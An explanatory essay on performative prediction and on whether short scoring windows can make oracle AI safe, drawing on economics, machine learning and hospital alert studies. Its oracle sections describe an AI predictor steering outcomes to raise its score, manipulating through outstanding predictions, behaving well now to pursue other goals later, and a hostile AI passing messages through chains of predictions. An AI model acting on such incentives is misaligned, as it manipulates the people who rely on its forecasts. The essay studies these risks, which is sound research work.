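# Why useful short-horizon predictions are the ones most able to influence their outcomes

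## How can a prediction change what it predicts, and what is a scoring window?

A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it is about, usually because people hear it and respond. Economists and sociologists have studied such predictions since the 1920s, mostly in price forecasts, bank rumors and election polls. Machine learning researchers began studying them in 2020. They also matter in AI safety, where some researchers hope to build powerful systems that only predict. If predictions can change the world, that restriction limits a system's influence less than it seems to. One suggested remedy is to grade each prediction over a period too short for it to affect its own grade.

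*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example from road navigation. After a concert, an accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation app shows a small country road as the faster way home. So many drivers take the country road that it stops being faster. The app may have measured the traffic accurately, but its estimate became wrong because drivers believed it and acted on it.

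Suppose the country road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. Suppose also that 800 drivers choose it if the app shows 10 minutes, so the drive takes 50 minutes. If the app shows 50 minutes, no one chooses the road, and the drive would take 10 minutes. Both estimates are self-defeating predictions, meaning they make themselves false. If the app shows 30 minutes, 400 drivers choose the road and the drive takes 30 minutes. That estimate is a fixed point, a prediction that is still accurate after people have responded to it.

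Forecasters do not reach fixed points automatically. With these figures, an app that always showed the last travel time it had measured would swing between 10 and 50 minutes all night. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) describes a similar problem in a model with two roads. Drivers choose between them using outdated travel times, and once the information is older than a critical age, the swings in traffic grow until everything jams. Even when traffic does stabilize, the result can be poor. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modeled a road network in which some drivers follow an app and the others keep to their habits. They proved that traffic always reaches a stable equilibrium, but in some equilibria only part of the traffic gets through and the rest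 accumulates at the starting point.

A prediction is self-fulfilling when people's responses to it push the outcome toward the forecast. Whether a prediction fulfills or defeats itself often depends on whether people want to do what others are doing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits" and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers.

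### From bank runs to machine learning

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" also began with bank runs. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound and has plenty of ready money. A rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their savings, the lines alarm other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts the rumor, which changed the bank's fate, with predictions about Halley's comet, which don't change its orbit. He was just as interested in how whoever spread the rumor can then point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right. In a footnote, he calls the opposite case, in which a prediction prevents what it predicts, a "suicidal prophecy" and sets it aside.

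A record of accuracy cannot distinguish a self-fulfilling prediction from one that was accurate without affecting the outcome. Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) proposes a counterfactual test. Suppose a teacher believes a student is gifted and therefore teaches the student better, and the student does well. The belief was self-fulfilling only if the student would have done worse under a teacher who expected less. Merton required the belief to be false at the start. Biggs also includes arbitrary beliefs, because sometimes there is not yet a fact that would make the belief true or false. For example, a crowd facing the police may be neither peaceful nor violent until the police decide how to treat it.

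Economists asked instead whether a public forecast could ever be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) cover this history in their survey *Performative Prediction*, beginning with Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described and so make itself wrong. Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered prices. Herbert Simon considered elections, where a published forecast can draw voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle.

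Let *p* be the published forecast of, say, a candidate's share of the vote, and let *R(p)* be the share that candidate receives once voters have seen the forecast. The forecast is correct if *p = R(p)*. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. Suppose *R* is also continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the result at some point. For a single quantity this is the intermediate value theorem, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to several quantities at once.

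The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist there unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

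Machine learning had mostly ignored the effect of predictions on outcomes. Its standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, regardless of the model built from them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the modern field, instead lets the data depend on the model in use. In its leading example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

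Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model, one that fits the data its own use produces, if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is a half or more, and 1 whenever the forecast is lower. No forecast can be right, and a forecaster who keeps changing the forecast to match the latest result alternates between 1 and 0.

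A forecaster can get around even this by randomizing. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the question of 1954 and proved, without assuming continuity, that forecasters can always use data to efficiently find randomized predictions that match outcomes on average. In the example with the jump, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49 percent and 51 percent. The event then happens half the time and the average forecast is 50 percent, so the forecasts are right overall but almost useless on any given occasion. Perdomo notes that, in general, predictions can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

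### Grading a forecast

Anyone who wants to train or pay a forecaster needs a way to grade probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, provided the prediction does not affect the outcome. The best-known example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

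Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 percent. If she reports 0.7, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Hedging at 0.5 also costs her 0.25. In general, if the true probability is *q* and she reports *p*, then

expected penalty = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

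The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest at 50 percent and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the true one. A weather forecaster cannot affect the rain, so all she can do is reduce this penalty to zero by reporting what she believes.

That reasoning holds only if *q* stays the same when *p* changes. This is true for rain, but for a bank run *q* depends on *p*, so the forecaster's choice of report also affects the uncertainty term.

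The same assumption underlies the training of large language models as well as weather forecasting. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that developers train these models to predict text using the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, with its sign reversed.

### Influence and the incentive to steer

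Oesterheld and colleagues give a worked version of the bank example. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chosen response function has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, where the forecast equals the resulting chance of a run. The 60 percent point acts as a tipping point. Under this function, a forecast of 50 percent calms readers slightly and leaves the real chance at about 48 percent, while a forecast of 70 percent raises it to about 72 percent.

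All three fixed points are honest forecasts, but they do not score alike. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 at 60 percent and only 0.09 at either 10 or 90 percent. A forecaster who had to be honest and cared about nothing but the score would therefore avoid 60 percent. It would also have no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves the bank to the one that probably ruins it. (Nor does the rule guarantee honesty here, since the report with the best expected score is often not a fixed point at all.)

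This example involves both influence and an incentive to steer, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping them apart. Influence is the difference a prediction makes to its outcome, whether or not the predictor intends that difference or gains from it. The incentive to steer is the extra score a predictor can earn by choosing a prediction for its effect on the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related distinction between learning, where a model improves by fitting the world as it is, and steering, where it improves by making the world easier for it to predict.

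A prediction can influence its outcome even when the predictor has no incentive to steer it. The rumor in Merton's parable destroyed a bank, though nobody was scoring it. If the newspaper stopped grading its AI, the AI would still have to publish some number, and depositors would still act on it. Changing the grading can therefore remove the incentive without removing the influence. But the incentive can't exist without influence, because the AI would have no way to improve its grade by steering the outcome.

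### Oracle AI and the short scoring window

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions or makes predictions. *Thinking inside the box*, an early analysis of the idea, presents it as one approach to the danger that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, but finds considerable difficulties even in this narrow design. One difficulty is that people act on the answers. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that developers score on accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable.

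One way to weaken that incentive is to build a myopic predictor, which optimizes only its score on the current question or within a short period. But a model that optimizes only for results people can check soon after it answers may do poor work on questions that take years to resolve. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from this problem.

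A prediction can improve its own score by changing its outcome only if somebody reads it and acts on it, the action changes the outcome, and the changed outcome counts toward the score. All of this takes time. If scoring closes before anyone's response has had an effect, the predictor's answer can't change the graded results. The true probability *q* then no longer depends on the answer, and honest reporting is again the best policy. A predictor scored over a whole year might also skew today's answer to make next month's questions easier, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were scored only on the next few minutes.

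Whether this works depends on three lengths of time that are easy to confuse. The horizon is the time between making a prediction and the event that settles it. The scoring window is the period after a prediction within which results count toward the predictor's score. The response delay is the time from publishing a prediction to the moment when people's actions start to change the outcome. (The age of the data behind a prediction, which caused the swings in the two-road traffic model, is a separate matter again.)

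In the concert example, suppose that at 10:00 p.m. the app publishes an estimate for cars that will reach the end of the country road at 11:00, so the horizon is one hour. If the first drivers change their route at 10:05 and immediately start to slow the road, the response delay is five minutes. The app's operator chooses the scoring window. If it runs until midnight, the operator can grade the estimate, but drivers have had 55 minutes to affect that grade. If it closes at 10:03, no driver has responded yet, but the operator has no result to grade because the 11:00 cars have not arrived. An estimate of conditions at 10:02 would fit inside that three-minute window, and nobody could act on it in time to influence the outcome.

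A predictor can therefore gain by steering the outcome of the question in front of it only when

response delay < horizon ≤ scoring window.

Cutting the window to three minutes removes the 11:00 estimate from the grading, so this condition no longer holds for it. The horizon and the response delay stay the same, so if the app keeps showing the estimate, drivers will keep turning off the main road because of it. An operator who still wants the 11:00 estimate to be accurate has to reward it by some other measure, such as how closely it matches the system's own revised estimate a few minutes later, which is the kind of substitute that Redwood Research proposes.

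## Why would the predictions most worth consulting be the ones that move their outcomes?

The operator of the concert app could safely grade an estimate of traffic two minutes ahead, because no driver had time to react to it. For the same reason, no driver could use it to choose a road. The main argument against relying on short scoring windows is that safety and uselessness go together like this wherever people consult a prediction in order to change what happens:

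1. A prediction has practical value only if it can change someone's decision.
2. If the predicted event is near, the prediction has to change that decision quickly.
3. If the decision aims at the predicted outcome, the response that makes the prediction useful is also the response through which it influences the outcome.
4. So a useful prediction of this kind influences its outcome before the result comes in, and any scoring window long enough to grade it also takes in the influence.

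Statement 4 follows if the other three are true, but each of those needs some qualification.

### What a prediction is worth

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision, an approach that *Informational Substitutes* (2017) credits to a 1966 paper by Howard. Let *s* be the prediction a person receives, *θ* the state of the world, and *u*(*a*, *θ*) the payoff from taking action *a* in that state. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the standard formula:

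value of *s* = E[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *θ*) | *s* ) ] − maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *θ*) ).

The first term is the average payoff for someone who picks the best action after seeing the prediction. The second is the payoff from the best action she could pick without seeing it. If the same action is best whatever the prediction is, the two terms are equal and the prediction has no value.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the formula to a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if there is no disease, and a fixed amount in between if she doesn't perform one. Suppose that amount is 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 50 percent. Suppose also that 10 percent of patients have the disease. A risk score that sorts patients into a 5 percent group and a 15 percent group is informative, but it has no value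 because the physician still performs no biopsies. A score that identifies one patient in ten as having an 80 percent chance of disease raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

A scoring rule measures a forecast's accuracy but not its value. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished how well weather forecasts match what happens (quality) from how much they benefit the people who use them (value).

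The first premise has exceptions. Many people read election forecasts out of curiosity. A more important exception for AI is a prediction used to test the predictor. A hospital might collect forecasts that nobody acts on to find out whether a system is accurate enough to use. These forecasts inform the later decision about whether to rely on the system, but they can't help the patients they are about.

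### From changing a decision to changing the outcome

A biopsy shows whether a patient has a disease but does not cause or cure it. The value-of-information formula usually treats the state of the world as fixed in this way, so a prediction can have value without influencing its outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast is making protective use of the forecast, which helps her cope with the rain but does not change whether it falls. The argument concerns preventive use, in which people act on a prediction to change the predicted outcome.

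Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, give a formula that fits this case. Let *Y* be the outcome if nobody acts, and *Yᵃ* the outcome after the best action that the available information allows. Then

action value = E[*u*(*Yᵃ*)] − E[*u*(*Y*)] − expected cost of acting.

If a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the first two terms give the change in the probability of a good outcome. If nobody would have acted without the prediction, that change is the prediction's influence. Its action value is then its influence minus the cost of acting, which is positive only if the influence is larger than the cost. This is the strongest form of the third premise, because the influence is the whole benefit.

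*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives an example from medicine, where predictions about how severe an illness is affect treatment, and so affect the patient's chance of survival. Hudson, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), calls people's reaction "the causal pathway by which a prediction affects outcomes". A prediction can also prevent harm only through this reaction, so anything that blocks it, such as switching off the oracle before anyone reads the answer, removes the preventive benefit along with the influence.

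A prediction that influences its outcome is not necessarily useful. Merton's rumor influenced the bank but was useful to no one, except perhaps whoever spread it. A prediction can also save money without influencing its outcome, if it persuades a hospital to stop giving a treatment that was not working.

Liu and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate prediction of an outcome can be useless for changing it. Their simplest model fits one of their own examples, a college that wants first-year students to return. Suppose a student returns only if she has enough time to study and has mastered the math prerequisites, and each condition fails independently for a quarter of students. About 44 percent will leave. Financial aid would give students enough time and tutoring would teach them the math, but a perfect list of who will leave doesn't show who needs which. Giving everyone on the list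 the same remedy would keep only 43 percent of them. If each remedy costs half as much per student as a returning student is worth, the college would spend more on either one than it gained.

Now suppose a test identifies the students who have the time but lack the math. It predicts who will leave less accurately, because it misses everyone with a different problem, but tutoring works for every student it identifies. Liu and colleagues proved that, in models of this type, predicting the outcome is almost never the best guide to improving it, except when a single action is decisive.

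This result supports the link between preventive value and influence, because the list is useless precisely when the college has no response that works well enough. It also shows a way around the argument, which applies to forecasts of the outcome people want to change but not to every answer that might help them change it. A math test, for example, measures what a student knows on the day she takes it. Tutoring her afterward may change whether she returns, but it can't change whether the test was right. A diagnosis like this can be useful immediately and still be safe to grade, as long as someone can check it.

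### An illustration from a hospital ward

In an example with invented figures, a monitoring system alerts staff that a patient may deteriorate in 12 hours. Staff need 1 hour to review the patient, and the treatment takes another 3 hours to work, so the response delay is 4 hours. Treatment lowers the patient's risk of deterioration from 20 percent to 12 percent. If staff respond to the alert, its preventive benefit is therefore 8 avoided deteriorations per 100 such patients, and its influence is the same reduction expressed as 8 percentage points of risk.

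Suppose the alert comes only 3 hours ahead. Staff finish their review with 2 hours left and begin a treatment that needs 3. The risk stays at 20 percent whether or not anyone has read the alert, so it has neither preventive value nor influence. The same is true of any horizon under 4 hours. (Staff could still use the time to prepare a bed in intensive care, which would be protective use.)

The hospital can choose how far ahead the alert looks and when scoring closes:

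| | 12-hour alert, scored at 12 hours | 12-hour alert, scoring closes at 3 hours | 3-hour alert, scored at 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the hospital grade the alert against the outcome? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deteriorations avoided per 100 alerts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Can the response to the alert affect its grade? | Yes | No | No |

The hospital can't choose a forecast that it can grade against the outcome, that helps staff prevent the outcome, and whose grade their response can't affect. Staff can prevent the outcome only if the response delay is shorter than the horizon, and the hospital can grade the forecast only if the horizon is no longer than the scoring window. Together, these are the same conditions under which a predictor can gain by steering the outcome it is predicting. A scoring window shorter than the response delay removes that possibility, but then no forecast that resolves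 within the window can help staff prevent the outcome.

If staff treat only patients whose forecast risk is 15 percent or more, and treatment lowers the real risk from 20 percent to 12 percent, the 12-hour alert cannot give a correct forecast. Any forecast of 15 percent or more leads to treatment and a real risk of 12 percent, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 20 percent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes the same "prophet's dilemma" for Covid-19, where a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing and a forecast of few cases does not. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says that in settings like these "accuracy can be a paradoxical notion".

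In a real ward, the change at 4 hours would be more gradual. Some nurses would review patients faster than others, and the treatment would begin to help before it took full effect. A 3-hour alert might then prevent a few deteriorations, and it would influence its outcome to the same extent.

How much warning a hospital needs also depends on how it organizes its response. If nurses could begin treatment without waiting for a review, and a faster drug worked within an hour, the 3-hour alert would become useful, and the outcome it predicts would start to depend on what staff did about it. A scoring window short enough to exclude influence this year may therefore be too long next year, even if nobody has changed the predictor. Hospitals have good reason to make such improvements, since responding faster saves patients.

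### Which predictions people consult

People are more likely to consult predictions about things they can act on, and to pay for predictions that help. A hospital, for example, buys an alert system to prevent patients from deteriorating. Antony Millner, an economist who studies the value of forecasts, described this kind of selection in his advice to the American Economic Association: "Think about what information would be useful for you to acquire."

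Suppose a system could answer 1,000 questions, and people could change the outcome in 100 of them. If users ask 80 of those 100 questions but only 45 of the other 900, people can change the outcome for 80 of the 125 predictions in use, or 64 percent, compared with 10 percent of all possible predictions. A developer who tested for influence on a random sample of the 1,000 questions would greatly underestimate how common it is among the predictions people use.

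Users also have reasons to prefer short horizons. In *Valuing Predictability*, Millner and Heyen (2017) imagine the head of a relief organization who learns on Sunday that a hurricane will reach the coast on Friday. The forecast is fairly precise about Monday and vague about Friday, but she will get a better one every day and can change her plans at some cost. In their mathematical model of such decisions, short-range accuracy is often worth more than long-range accuracy, even when changing plans is expensive. They also found that, over 45 years of forecasting the paths of Atlantic hurricanes, errors fell most at the longest lead times, but for many decision makers most of the added value came from improvements at short and medium lead times.

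Millner and Heyen's model assumes that the decision maker cannot influence the state of the world, which is true of hurricanes, but the same considerations apply to prevention. Ward staff would probably prefer an alert 5 hours ahead to one 12 hours ahead if it were more accurate, since it would still leave time for treatment. An alert 3 hours ahead would come too late for prevention, however accurate it was. People who want to prevent an outcome will therefore tend to favor horizons only a little longer than their response delay. A short scoring window is more likely to include predictions with these horizons than any others that can influence their outcomes.

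Designers of oracle AI are also tempted to ask questions whose answers can influence the outcome. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong announced a contest with $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle. The oracle would receive its reward by the end of a single episode, so that it had no incentive for longer-term manipulation. One of Armstrong's sample questions was which AI safety team to fund. The episode would last a year, and the oracle would be rewarded if the team it picked outperformed another chosen at random. The question is useful because the answer decides who gets the money, which may itself help that team win. Armstrong accepted that such answers are self-confirming, and tried to limit the damage by restricting the oracle to a short list of possible answers.

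One commenter on the contest suggested using only short-range oracles. The commenter had a different concern, that a hostile future AI could pass messages back through a chain of predictions, but also predicted that "people will be tempted to bend" the rule and use longer ranges to get more power.

Two things weaken the selection effect. First, people consult many predictions, including most weather forecasts, to protect themselves from an outcome they can't change, so the demand for predictions they can act on only partly favors predictions that change their outcomes. Second, successful prevention can damage a predictor's reputation. In the ward example, staff receive 100 alerts giving a 20 percent risk, but only 12 patients deteriorate. Anyone who judged the system by that record alone would think it overstates the risk, and might stop responding to its alerts.

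### Rewarding an oracle only for the near future

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) mostly discusses oracles that treat each prediction as a separate episode and optimize only its accuracy, however long it takes to resolve. It also briefly considers a version of the short scoring window, in which an episode is a short length of time and the oracle optimizes only for the state of the world at the end. The result depends on whether the oracle's objective gives value to unresolved predictions or only to resolved ones.

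Suppose episodes last an hour, and the newspaper's AI from the earlier example has forecast a bank run for next week. If outstanding predictions count toward its reward, the reward at the end of the hour has to depend on how likely the run looks at that point. A more alarming forecast could change that likelihood as soon as depositors read it, days before any run. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that this influence is immediate, so an oracle that values outstanding predictions has an opportunity to manipulate outcomes however short the episode is. Redwood Research's idea of grading a forecast against a later forecast raises a similar problem, because people may respond to the first forecast before the system makes the second.

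If only resolved predictions count, the oracle can still gain by influencing which predictions resolve during the episode and how, including ones it made earlier. The hope is that the episode is too short for manipulation to work. But the oracle then has a reason to be accurate only about events that resolve within the episode, which limits what it can usefully predict. Hudson and Treutlein thought that developers might be able to chain such predictions to forecast further ahead, and that short episodes might help prevent a different problem, in which a model behaves well now so that it can pursue other goals later. They were not optimistic about using short episodes to get safe predictions.

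They object that the limit leaves out too many questions. In the ward example, if episodes are shorter than the response delay, the limit leaves out every forecast that staff could have used to prevent the outcome.

### Don't long-range predictions have more influence?

One objection is that a longer horizon gives a prediction more time to change its outcome. In the ward example, the 12-hour alert changes the risk by 8 percentage points, while the 3-hour alert doesn't change it. With years to respond, people can build hospitals or pass laws. Among other examples of predictions that shape the world, Perdomo cites climate forecasts, which affect policies that affect the climate.

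Redwood Research describes a scenario in which several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will remain cautious about releasing new models over the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that it can't risk slowing down alone, so it speeds up too. The forecast comes true mainly because the companies believed it, and six months gave them plenty of time to act on it.

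The objection is correct that short-range predictions do not change the world more than long-range ones overall. The claim that they have more influence holds only for influence that occurs within the scored period and that people can trace to the prediction.

Steering an outcome can improve a forecaster's score only if the result arrives before scoring closes. A forecast for 2050 might change a country's energy policy, but if scoring closes at the end of this month, the effect on the climate of 2050 can't change the forecaster's score. Some predictions that resolve by the end of the month concern things nobody can change in time. Others leave people time to intervene. These are the ones worth consulting for prevention, and their scores depend on what people do. Which predictions belong to this group depends on when scoring closes. If the developer kept scoring open until 2050, the energy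 forecast would belong to it too.

Influence is also easier to trace over short periods. A hospital could show the alert to staff for some patients, withhold it for similar ones, and know within a day how much difference it made. For a forecast about 2050, there is no comparable country that never heard it, and other forecasts and events will also have had effects by then. Newer forecasts may also replace it, just as the relief organization's Monday forecast replaces Sunday's. The original may then have had little influence by the end, unless people had already done something they couldn't undo, such as releasing an AI model early because they expected their competitors to. A long-range forecast that prompts such decisions can have far more influence than any ward alert, and a short scoring window would neither reduce that influence nor help anyone measure it.

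## How fast and how strongly do people's responses change predicted outcomes?

The ward alert example in the last section used invented figures, but hospitals have run real alerts of this kind for more than a decade. Researchers have used those hospitals' records to estimate how much the alerts changed patients' outcomes.

### Half a day's warning on the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California, introduced an alert for deteriorating patients at 19 of its hospitals in stages between August 2016 and early 2019. Every hour, a statistical model estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. When the risk reached 8 percent, a nurse at a remote center checked the patient's record and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the physician.

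*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) used the staged rollout to compare patients at hospitals with and without an active alert system. At hospitals that had not yet switched the system on, the researchers calculated afterward which patients would have set off an alert. Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8 percent died within 30 days where the alert was active and 20.4 percent where it was not. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the alert, and the risk of admission to intensive care 9 percent lower. Only about 8 percent of ward patients reached the threshold, so the effect across all ward patients was much smaller, at roughly 3 deaths avoided per 1,000.

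These figures show how much the program helped patients, but they don't directly measure how much the alert changed the event it predicted. The forecast covered 12 hours, while deaths were counted over 30 days, so some of the avoided deaths would have come long after the forecast period ended. The study also doesn't report how quickly clinicians responded, because Escobar could not establish when they acted after an alert or exactly what they did. Treatments and vital-sign checks did not differ noticeably between the two groups.

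The hospitals may therefore have been improving anyway as they adopted the program. But a general improvement in care would probably also have helped patients who never reached the threshold, and deaths among them hardly changed. Those patients were much less likely to die to begin with, though, so the comparison doesn't rule out a general improvement.

A smaller study at Stanford Hospital comes closer to measuring influence on the predicted event itself. The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial score from 0 to 100 that software recalculates every 15 minutes. Stanford had tested the score as a forecast of emergencies 6 to 18 hours ahead. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an alert to meet, work through a checklist and consider preventive steps.

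Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose scores peaked just below and just above the alert threshold of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as sick as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second sets off an alert. If outcomes jump at 65, the alert is the most likely reason. Among about 950 patients within 7 points of the threshold, those just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those just below it to need the rapid-response team, go to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest. The researchers found no significant jump when they ran the same test on data from before the alert existed.

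The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points. The interval includes zero once patients more than about 9 points from the threshold are added. Gallo and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold, and it measures the combined effect of the alert, meeting and checklist.

Another weakness of the method is that an alert could change the score used to decide which patients were comparable. Gallo and colleagues sorted patients by their highest score, but a patient treated after an alert may recover before the score climbs any further. They looked for signs of this, such as scores bunching at the threshold, and found none.

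### Sepsis alerts and the first few hours

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives clinicians less time. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, studied a sepsis alert called TREWS at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within 3 hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in the hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of about 19 percent.

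This is one of the few studies that tie an outcome to the speed of the response, but the hospitals didn't randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed quickly. A clinician may respond sooner on a well-staffed shift or when a patient's symptoms are easier to interpret, and either could improve the patient's chances even without the alert. The researchers adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

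A randomized trial in Thailand provides better evidence about how quickly clinicians respond to a prediction, though not about how quickly outcomes change. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68 percent of sepsis patients in the group with a machine learning alert received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. By three hours the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. An alert can therefore change what clinicians do in under an hour, but most patients in both groups would have been treated within that time without one. Any benefit from the alert must have come from the minority who were treated sooner because of it.

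### What the randomized trials show

The evidence from randomized trials is weaker. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomized trials of systems for spotting deterioration in hospital patients outside intensive care. For alerts and displays based on predictive models, the estimated odds of death were 22 percent higher than under standard care, but the plausible range ran from 39 percent lower than standard care to more than twice as high. The estimated odds of an unplanned transfer to intensive care were 5 percent lower, with a range from 42 percent lower to 52 percent higher.

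Ranges this wide are compatible with the benefits that Escobar reported, with no effect at all, and with serious harm. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in these comparisons as very low and warned against concluding that the systems don't work. Several of the trials were small pilots. In another, staff moved patients who seemed sicker to beds where the risk display was switched on, which spoiled the comparison. (This was itself a response to the predictor, though not the one the trial was meant to measure.)

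Differences in how hospitals respond may explain some of the disagreement. The Kaiser program had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock, with no regular patients of their own. Some systems in the trials only displayed a risk score and left staff to notice it. Escobar describes an earlier study in which ward nurses largely ignored an automated warning score, and the score had no effect on deaths or intensive care admissions. Studies of alerts therefore measure the hospital's response at least as much as they measure the model.

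The trials also show that the same alert can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling, depending on which event it predicts. Many deterioration models count a transfer to intensive care as part of the predicted outcome. The forecast looks wrong if the alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays on the ward. If the alert instead leads a cautious physician to transfer the patient, the forecast looks right because the alert helped cause the transfer, though the patient may be better off in either case.

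Both patterns occur in practice. Admissions to intensive care fell in the Kaiser hospitals, but in a trial of a system called CONCERN, Yin and colleagues report that unanticipated transfers rose while the risk of death fell. Grading such a system on whether its predicted transfers took place would raise its score when a warning led to a helpful transfer and lower it when a warning led to care that made the transfer unnecessary.

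### Why a successful alert appears to lose accuracy

Hospitals usually judge a risk model by its calibration and its discrimination. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk deteriorate. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

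Successful treatment can lower both the number of patients who deteriorate and the model's AUROC. Suppose a ward has 100 patients with a 20 percent risk and 100 with a 4 percent risk, and a model correctly separates the two groups. If nobody acts, 24 patients deteriorate, 20 of them from the high-risk group, and the AUROC is 0.69. If staff treat the high-risk group and reduce its risk to 12 percent, only 16 patients deteriorate, and the AUROC falls to 0.64. If a better treatment cut that group's risk to 4 percent, the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing, even though the model would be helping patients most.

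A manager who saw only the falling score might switch the model off. Retraining it on the ward's new records could be just as harmful. Those records would show that patients of this kind rarely deteriorate, because staff have been treating them. Unless the retrained model accounted for the treatment, it would rate these patients as low risk and stop flagging them, and their actual risk would rise again.

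van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call this the "beneficial self-defeating" case. They also proved a stricter result about calibration. Suppose a model is well calibrated on past patients and remains so after clinicians begin using it to choose treatments. Then each group of patients that the model distinguishes has the same chance of the outcome as before. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In both cases the model did nothing to improve the outcome it predicts.

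The proof assumes that clinicians previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only patients on one side of a cutoff, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In this simple setting, the result corresponds to the claim that a preventive forecast is useful only if it influences its outcome. The influence shows up as a loss of calibration, so a hospital that requires calibration to stay the same would reject every model that helped prevent the outcome it predicted.

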